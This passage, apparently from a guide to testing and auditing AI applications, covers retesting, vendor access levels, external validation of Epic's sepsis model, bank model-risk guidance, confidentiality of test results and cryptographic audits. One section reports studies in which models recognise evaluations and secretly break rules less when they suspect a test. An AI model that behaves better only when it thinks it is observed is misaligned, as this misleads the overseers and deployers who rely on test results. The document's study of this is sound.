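An organisation can remedy both problems by naming the groups that matter in advance, as in fairness testing, and collecting more cases from them. The hospital could include 200 reports from patients with the rare disease, even though they make up a tenth of its patients. It would then have to weight those reports as a tenth of the total when calculating the overall error rate.

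### When a result expires

A test result describes one version of an application, used by certain people at a certain time. It can stop being true if the deployer changes the model or its instructions, or if the vendor updates the model without notice. It can also stop being true while the software stays the same, for example if a laboratory changes the layout of its reports, or if a chatbot built for nurses becomes available to patients, who describe their symptoms differently.

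IMDA sets out three occasions for retesting:

| Occasion | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Run a small, targeted part of the original tests, and expand it if there have been larger changes |
| User feedback about situations the tests missed | Update the tests to cover them |
| Significant change, such as a new feature, model, system prompt or connection to other software | Repeat the same tests and compare |

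It gives no fixed interval for the scheduled reviews, because some fields change faster than others. It also notes that the tests may need updating where safety depends on recent information, such as clinical guidance. If doctors adopt new guidelines for follow-up after a colonoscopy, some answers in the hospital's answer key become wrong, and a summariser that still follows the old guidelines would keep its high score.

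A small retest takes little effort but detects only large changes. Suppose an application's failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%. A retest with 50 prompts has a 22% chance of showing no failures. Even if it shows one, the same retest would fairly often have shown a failure at the old rate too.

Repeating the same prompts after a change is more informative if the deployer compares individual answers as well as totals. An old version and a new one might each fail six of 200 prompts and score 97%. If they fail different prompts, the update has fixed six problems and created six others. The deployer can see this only if it kept the old answers.

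### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic also fails if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied whether models can recognise a test in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests when the transcript showed an AI agent at work.

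A second 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models would secretly break rules or withhold information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the models misbehaved less when they believed this. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

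For an ordinary application, how much it matters that a model can detect a test depends on what the deployer is testing. A summariser that receives past colonoscopy reports in their usual format has few clues that it is being tested, and there is no obvious reason why it would read polyp sizes more carefully if it detected the test. The concern is greater for tests of whether an application will break a rule, for example by giving dangerous instructions or moving money without permission. These tests often contain clues, such as invented company names, empty mailboxes or prompts copied from a public benchmark. A model that detects them may behave better than it would with real customers.

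Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model can recognise the prompts as a test. A deployer can make the tests more realistic by using real inputs and the application's normal settings. After launch, it can also have people check a random sample of real answers. If failures are clearly more common in the sample than in the test, the deployer should stop quoting the test score, even if it doesn't yet know whether the model recognised the test or the prompts were unlike real questions.

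## Testing a system built on someone else's model

A deployer that sees more failures in real use than in its tests often can't look inside the model to find out why, because the model belongs to a vendor. The tests it can run depend on how much of the system the vendor lets it see.

### Four levels of access

| What the deployer has | What it can test | What it must take from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
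| The finished product, used through its screens | Whether the output is right for its own cases, a few at a time unless the product saves its output | Which model is inside, how the parts work and whether anything has changed |
| An interface through which a program can send inputs | Thousands of cases, repeated runs, and pairs of inputs that differ in one detail | What the model learned from, and that the same model answers every time |
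| The model file | The same things without usage limits, on a version that stays fixed, plus the model's inner workings | Where the training data came from and what the developer left out |
| The training data as well | Whether the test cases were in the training data, whom the data omit, and how the developer defined a right answer | That the data are complete and genuine |

The first two levels are called black-box access because the deployer can send inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the model's workings or training data. This is enough for many questions. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* gives the example of a researcher who may need only an application's inputs and outputs to tell whether it has discriminated unlawfully. A bank that has bought a credit model could send it the same application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and see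 whether the score changes. It could also calculate every error rate in the earlier fairness example, since these need only predictions and true outcomes.

Black-box access is less useful for explaining a result. If changing the gender doesn't change the score, the model may still rely on something correlated with gender, such as part-time work, and the bank has to guess what to test next. With the model's file, the bank could read the weights of a simple model, but the file would help much less for a large language model because nobody can read billions of weights that way.

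A deployer with access to the training data could check whether the vendor's high score came from questions in that data. A hospital without that access can avoid the problem by testing on last month's patient reports, which the vendor has never had. An outsider would find it much harder to work out how the vendor defined a right answer.

### Connecting the AI Verify toolkit to a remote model

A bank can't load a bought model into the AI Verify toolkit as a file if the vendor won't share the file. AI Verify Foundation's *Connect to AI Model API* describes how the toolkit can instead reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The bank enters the model's address and login details, and specifies which column of the test data goes in which field of the request. The toolkit then sends the test cases and collects the predictions. According to AI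 Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, this works with any AI framework, but only for tabular data such as loan records.

It is unclear how well version 2.0 of the toolkit supports testing a model through an API. The AI Verify Foundation's introduction to that version lists a model API among the possible inputs. But the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes only loading a file, and its *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* explains only how to upload one. A deployer should try the connection before promising anyone a test. Applications built on language models don't have this difficulty, because Project Moonshot connects to them through an interface.

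### Usage limits, missing records, contracts and updates

A vendor's interface may limit requests per second, and both toolkits have settings for staying within a limit. The example in AI Verify Foundation's *Connecting to LLMs* allows ten calls a second but only one at a time, so the speed depends on how fast the model answers. At two seconds per answer, the 198,884 prompts in Moonshot's toxic language test would take more than four and a half days.

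Explainability tests can be even slower. The mock credit model has eight features, which form 256 combinations. If the software fills in the missing features from 100 background applicants, it needs about 25,600 predictions to explain one decision and 64 million to explain all 2,500 test cases. At ten predictions a second, that takes 74 days. If the vendor's interface accepts many records in one request, the toolkit can send them together, and with 1,000 records per request the job takes less than two hours. A deployer that can't do this could explain a random sample of decisions instead and state the sample's size in its report.

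To find out where an answer went wrong, testers need a trace, a record of intermediate steps such as the documents a search returned. A product that shows only its answers doesn't provide one. Ten testers in Singapore's 2025 pilot used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside the deployers' networks in the time available. The AI Verify Foundation reports that these platforms could still work if the application had an external API, or if the deployer sent out inputs, outputs and traces with suitable safeguards. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, which is a test copy of the system. A deployer that has bought the whole application can share only the traces its vendor supplies, so it should ask for them before signing.

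The contract should state whether the deployer may send attack prompts, which the vendor could otherwise mistake for a real attack, and whether it may give an outside tester access. It should also state how much notice the vendor will give before changing the model. If the contract allows testing but forbids publishing the results, the deployer can use them to protect itself but not to assure its customers.

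A deployer that has the model file needn't worry about unannounced updates, because it decides when to replace the file. A deployer without the file can record the exact version the vendor reports for each test. The Moonshot example lists its model only as "gpt-4", so a later reader could not tell which version produced the answers.

The deployer can also send the model a fixed set of prompts every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. The wording will vary even if the model hasn't changed, so the deployer first has to measure how much variation is normal. A larger difference is a reason to repeat the full test, even if the vendor has not announced a change.

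### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

American hospitals provide a well-documented case of users testing a vendor's claim with their own data. Epic Systems, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplies a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early.

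Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked this claim against their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. They had no access to the model's workings, but the hospital had its scores and the patients' outcomes. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

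Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about 12% of its flags were right. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert is most likely to help.

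The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. A hospital that had only Epic's figure could not have detected this problem.

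Epic disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold low, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A low threshold does have that effect, but a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed, and would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This defence is more relevant because hospitals use the model to save lives, but an association in one health system is weak evidence that the alerts caused the reduction.

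In a second Michigan study, published in 2024, researchers thought that some of the model's data might reflect doctors' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). For instance, patients don't get a blood culture until they show symptoms. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC in this study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

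### Other hospitals and other Epic models

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected 22 studies that tested Epic's models outside the company. For five models they could combine results from several studies:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Combined AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
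| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration held up and its figure for readmission was only slightly high, so a hospital can't correct a vendor's figures by subtracting a fixed amount. The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. In one network of nine, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital can't rely on even an accurate average to judge how well the model works on its own patients.

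Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, with its scores hidden from staff. They also warn that unfavourable studies may go unpublished, which would make the combined results too favourable. The bias could also run the other way, because a famous product's failure makes an attractive paper.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of the sepsis model, which a hospital can train further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan's. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's claim was about right. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

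A hospital can't tell from a good AUROC where to set the alert or how many flagged patients will have sepsis. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Even at the right setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Even the 60% figure favours the model, because it leaves out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model catches 42% of Michigan's cases.

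Wong and colleagues also tested a model that was already sending alerts to staff. Their definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and would then be counted as correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance, but the old version had also been sending alerts, so the earlier rates may have been affected too.

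Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Before deciding whether to use the new version, they ran it silently for more than five months, on 198,494 visits. Under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. Under two other standard definitions it was 0.94 and 0.85, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could pick the most favourable one.

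They conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. However, using the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

A hospital that trains the new version on its own records helps build the model it is testing, whereas Michigan in 2021 was a customer checking a supplier's product. The hospital must therefore keep the test patients out of the training data. Mass General Brigham did this by training on visits from early 2023 and testing on visits from 2024.

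Small hospitals may not have enough records to train the model on. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 11,215 visits between them during the test, and at that rate each would need almost three years to reach 35,000. Small hospitals can't use the four-site study to predict how the model would perform without local training, because all four sites had trained it on their own records.

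Good results for the second version don't apply to hospitals that still use the first. According to Epic, 95 organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 used the first.

Outsiders can't easily check Epic's side of these comparisons. Patel and colleagues took its figures from documents that only people with institutional access can open, and Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

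### How many hospitals check

Michigan and Mass General Brigham have research staff who can run such studies. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey to examine what other hospitals do. The University of Minnesota reports that about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the study used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive specifies that the hospitals ran these checks on their own data.

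Hospitals with more money were more likely to check their predictive AI models, as were hospitals that had built their own models rather than using their records vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The second difference is worrying because a buyer knows less about a model than its builder does and has more need to test it locally.

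Newer figures are higher, partly because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from an office of the US health department, reports that 82% of hospitals using such models in 2024 evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias. The share that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. The 2023 shares are so close to those of Nong and colleagues that both probably count the same thing, so the improvement in a year was about 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias.

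Another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they evaluated their models for accuracy. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, and those that did were describing their own practice. "Evaluated" could mean a silent trial on 198,494 visits or a few hours of checking in a spreadsheet. The difference matters most for bought models, since 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from their records vendor.

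### What bank supervisors expect

In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, American bank supervisors expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that vendors may not hand over their code, data or methods, but still expects someone inside or outside the bank to validate a bought model. The bank should learn how the vendor designed the model, which data the vendor used and how well the model performs. It should then keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and justify and evaluate any changes made to suit its business.

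The Michigan researchers compared predictions with outcomes, which doesn't require access to the code. This method works less well for loans, because a bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, whereas a hospital eventually learns what happened to most patients.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

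It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model therefore has detailed advice on validating it, but none written for chatbots it buys, which may be harder to test. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative ones and agents.

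## Keeping data, tests and results confidential

A bank that has validated a credit model it bought may be unable to show anyone the results. The test records contain customers' incomes, the vendor's contract protects the model, and the bank's lawyers may worry that a rejected applicant could use poor results against the bank. Organisations tend to call all of this "confidential", but some of these are much better reasons for withholding results than others.

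### Four things to protect

| What is kept private | Who wants it private | Legitimate reason | Self-serving reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the test | Patients, customers and job applicants, and the deployer that holds their records | They did not agree to let strangers read their records | The deployer can cite privacy to refuse every outside check, even one on anonymised records |
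| The design of the system | Mainly the vendor | Rivals could copy it, and fraudsters could learn to get round it | It may rely on something crude or unlawful |
| The test itself | Whoever wrote it | Developers could train a model on the questions | The test may be easy or faulty |
| An unfavourable result | The deployer and the vendor | Attackers could exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it | A bad score loses customers and helps people who sue |

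The case for secrecy is strongest for personal data and weakest for unfavourable results. Protecting personal data is a poor excuse for hiding a result, because a hospital can publish its AI summariser's error rate without publishing any patient's report. Disclosing a security flaw can help attackers, but that danger ends once someone fixes the flaw. A deployer that withholds something should therefore say what it is protecting and for how long.

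### What a locally run toolkit solves

A company can run the AI Verify toolkit on its own computers without sharing its customers' records or its model. This removes the best excuse for not testing. But outsiders don't see the testing, so they don't know which cases the company left out or how many attempts it made.

Outsiders also can't tell which model the company tested. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report names the model file and the test dataset, but anyone can give a different file the same name. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, would be better evidence because changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the report contained the model's hash, an inspector could later check whether the company is using the model it tested.

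Local testing is less private for applications built on language models. Project Moonshot runs on the deployer's computers, but some of its tests use GPT-4o as the grader and so send the application's answers to OpenAI. If a hospital tested for leaks using real patient records, any record the application leaked would also go to OpenAI. The hospital could avoid this by using invented records or running the grader on its own machines.

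Once the company has a result, it must decide how much to share. The sample report advises grouping sensitive factors into generic categories, which is reasonable for commercial secrets. A bank could replace income, loan amount and loan interest with "finances", and honest readers would lose little information.

The advice works badly for age, gender and race, because merging them would hide the information a rejected applicant most needs. Grouping them would also protect little intellectual property, since applicants know what the form asked them. A better rule would let companies group commercial factors but require them to list each legally protected characteristic separately.

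### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

Anyone can check a published test for mistakes, but developers can also train or tune their models on it. This can happen by accident when training data collected from the internet include the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The paper also points out that a tester who sends prompts through a vendor's interface gives the vendor those prompts in readable form. A private test then stays private only if the vendor keeps its promise not to store them.

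MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, tries to combine openness and secrecy in AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplies some of Moonshot's prompts. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grade. It has also written reserve prompts, which it can swap into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the old ones.

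MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | May the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to all | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

The web page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean a tenth of the secret prompts were public. The paper says the demo prompts come from the practice set, which makes more sense.

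The practice and official prompts come from one pool, so a system that has not been tuned to the practice prompts should score about the same on both. If it gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, chance will rarely make the two scores differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points. A system that gives 2% unsafe answers in online practice and 3% in the official test has probably been tuned to the practice prompts.

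The comparison can't detect every kind of tuning. Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and they could write some as variations of an original. If one variation went into the practice set and another into the official set, a developer who trained on the first would also do better on the second. Hiding the official prompts prevents developers from memorising them, but developers can still learn the suppliers' style.

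Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, covering at most 750 prompts across four languages. MLCommons also keeps the details of its grader secret, because a developer who had the grader could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. Yet *AILuminate* names the grader's mistakes as the largest source of error its makers have seen. They designed the grader to miss few unsafe answers, accepting that it would wrongly flag many safe ones. A company that gets a poor official grade can't read the prompts to see whether it deserved the grade. MLCommons could reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts read the secret set under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they think of it.

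MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops companies from rehearsing on the practice prompts and then advertising their scores, but it also stops critics from publishing bad results. Read literally, the ban covers results from any part of AILuminate, so it would also apply to a deployer that published its privacy grade from Moonshot, unless MLCommons has agreed otherwise.

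A deployer that writes its own test has a simpler version of the same problem, because its engineers can tune the application until it passes. The hospital could give its engineers 200 past reports to work with and have another department hold back 100 more for a single final test.

### Mobley v. Workday

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company that tests its hiring software for bias may therefore create evidence that people suing it can use. One way to keep the results out of court is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

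Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. He and three other named applicants allege, but have not proved, that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court will consider on 9 March 2027 whether the case can go ahead as a full class action.

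On 29 May 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler refused the applicants' request for Workday's bias tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that Workday had not given the data to a regulator.

The applicants had a serious objection. Under *Upjohn*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, a company can't keep a fact confidential merely by telling it to a lawyer, and a gap between the scores of black and white applicants looks like a fact. According to Favro's *AI Governance*, the judge replied that the lawyers had chosen these materials, which could reveal their thinking about the case. This is a better reason for protecting the lawyers' choice of data than for protecting the result.

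The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The judge held that merely mentioning the tests did not give it up. A company can therefore advertise its bias testing while withholding the results from people who say its product is biased. A statement that a company "tests for bias" is, by itself, no evidence that the product is fair, since the company could truthfully make it even if the results were terrible.

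Privilege can also keep results from people inside the company who could use them. Workday gave access to the data, code and results only to those who needed them to give legal advice, and Favro recommends similar limits to other companies because wider circulation could defeat the claim of privilege. A vendor would struggle to use the same test both to get privileged advice and to reassure customers, so it has to choose one purpose before it starts or run two tests.

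The applicants also failed to get the data to run their own test. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to demand its customers' applicant records, so she could not order Workday to produce them. Some of the employers the applicants asked had told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to hand over documents it had prepared on its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

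This is one judge's order about evidence, and other courts may be stricter. Favro contrasts it with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs because it was a business document. Red-teaming records often look much like that spreadsheet.

### Protection for companies that test themselves

The best argument for keeping such tests private is that companies might otherwise avoid testing, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But this justifies protecting only companies that fix what they find. American lenders have a rule along these lines, which CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets out. (The CFPB is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

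A lender that voluntarily tests whether it complies with the law against credit discrimination can keep the results from regulators and applicants in cases under that law. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must correct the cause and compensate any real applicant the test identified as a victim. It can't withhold the fact that it ran a test, or the test's method, scope and dates. It loses the protection if it voluntarily shows any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself. It therefore can't publish a test's good results and keep the bad ones confidential.

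The rule covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants. It expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. A bank would probably be protected if it tested its credit model on pairs of invented applicants who differed only in gender, but probably not if it ran AI Verify's fairness test on past loans, although that test is just as useful. The rule also lets lenders claim attorney-client privilege for the same test, whether or not they correct the problems it finds.

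The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in 2026, rewards testing in another way. A defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming, may not be found liable. Penalties can otherwise reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured. The clause doesn't require the company to correct the violation or tell anyone about it. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing, though a court might well reject that reading.

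The reward for fairness testing is smaller than it looks, because the Texas law forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate and states that unequal outcomes alone are not enough to show intent. A gap in a fairness test would therefore rarely be a violation. Testing also produces more information for the state to request. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand the company's performance measures and the system's known limitations, and a company that has never tested has little to hand over.

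Lawmakers could protect a company from penalties if it finds a problem and fixes it, while still letting a regulator see the test result.

### Signed results from protected hardware

Deployers and vendors can also use technology to limit what an auditor sees. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), some business groups object to compulsory outside audits, partly because these might violate intellectual property rights. The report also mentions a proposal called structured transparency, under which an auditor gets answers to specific questions instead of all the underlying data. One way to do this is with protected hardware, which uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

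Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. A test goes like this:

1. The enclave starts up with published software. The chip signs a hash of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract, and the signature shows that the chip is genuine.
2. The model's owner and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.
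3. The owner encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and publishes the statement in a public log.
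6. When a customer later uses the model inside an enclave, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It can also sign each answer.

The last step is valuable because it deals with a vendor that tests one model and supplies another.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The enclaves had no graphics processors, the chips that normally run language models. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a difference of about 48 times. The paper's summary gives a factor of 21.7, but the paper's own figures show that this factor is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, compared with the graphics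 processor.

Even at 48 times the cost, a test of 12,000 prompts with 100 tokens each would be affordable, at about $70 instead of $1.40. The delay would be more inconvenient, as the test would take seven and a half days instead of under two hours.

The hardware also required compressing the model, which lowered its score on general knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The signed score is therefore evidence about the compressed model, which differs slightly from the full one.

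Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which removes most of the delay. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four processors and 3% slower on eight. With badly configured software, the slowdown in their tests was 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They did not test whether the protection can be broken.

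Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the software group OpenMined, used this kind of hardware to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Staff from AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI, submitted encrypted AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, then decrypted and graded the answers themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The paper is evidence that such a test is possible, but it gives no safety scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

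A hospital could use the same method to test a vendor's model on real patient reports without showing the vendor the reports or seeing the model. In practice, it would have to trust several parties:

- The chip's maker has to protect its keys and design a chip without serious flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves.
- Whoever holds the machine has to leave it alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that designers of newer protected hardware have given up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. The organisation under test should therefore not be the one that houses the machine.
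- Both sides have to be sure that the other's hidden code won't smuggle out their secrets. Trask and colleagues propose to limit hidden code to a list of harmless operations, but Google's code was too complicated for that, and AVERI accepted code that nobody outside could fully inspect.

Google owned the model in this pilot, ran the computers and operated the service that checked the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues disclose this and plan to improve it. They also report that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs, so a small hospital seems unlikely to try this soon without help.

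### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. It is a piece of mathematics that convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The secret numbers here are the model's weights, the parameters that determine its answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test results:

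1. The model's owner translates the model into a long list of equations that every correct run must satisfy. This produces a large proving key, which the owner uses to make proofs, and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The owner runs the model on the test cases and records the answers.
3. For each answer, the owner makes a proof that it came from that input and from weights with a particular hash.
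4. The owner publishes the proofs and answers. Anyone can check them and calculate the score.
5. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the owner to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

Checking a proof is quick, but making one can be very slow:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 KB |
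| Random forest (many small decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

These proving times are manageable for a simple credit model. The one in AI Verify's sample report is a logistic regression tested on 2,500 cases, and at 0.1 seconds per proof, proving them all would take about four minutes. A language model needs a proof for each token, so proving a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take more than three days on one machine. The owner could generate the proofs in parallel, but the Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

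Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that it took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Making proofs is still far too slow for long answers. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

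Researchers are trying to reduce the delay in several ways. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by the model's layers so many machines can work on it at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs that stay the same size however large the model is. The fixed size helps the person who checks the proof, but the owner still has to produce it.

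*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a shortcut in which the owner commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and the checker inspects a small part of it. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But each inspection reveals some of the model's weights, and a checker who sees only part of the record can miss a false entry elsewhere. Of these methods, only protected hardware is both fast and fully private for a large language model today, provided one trusts the chip.

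With either method, the parties have to decide how much of the result to reveal. South and colleagues note that publishing every answer could help a rival train a copy of the model, while publishing only the overall score can hide bias. For example, a high overall score for a face recognition system could hide the fact that it works well mainly on white men. The parties should therefore agree beforehand to report the number of right and wrong answers for each group.

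### Twenty samples and one signature

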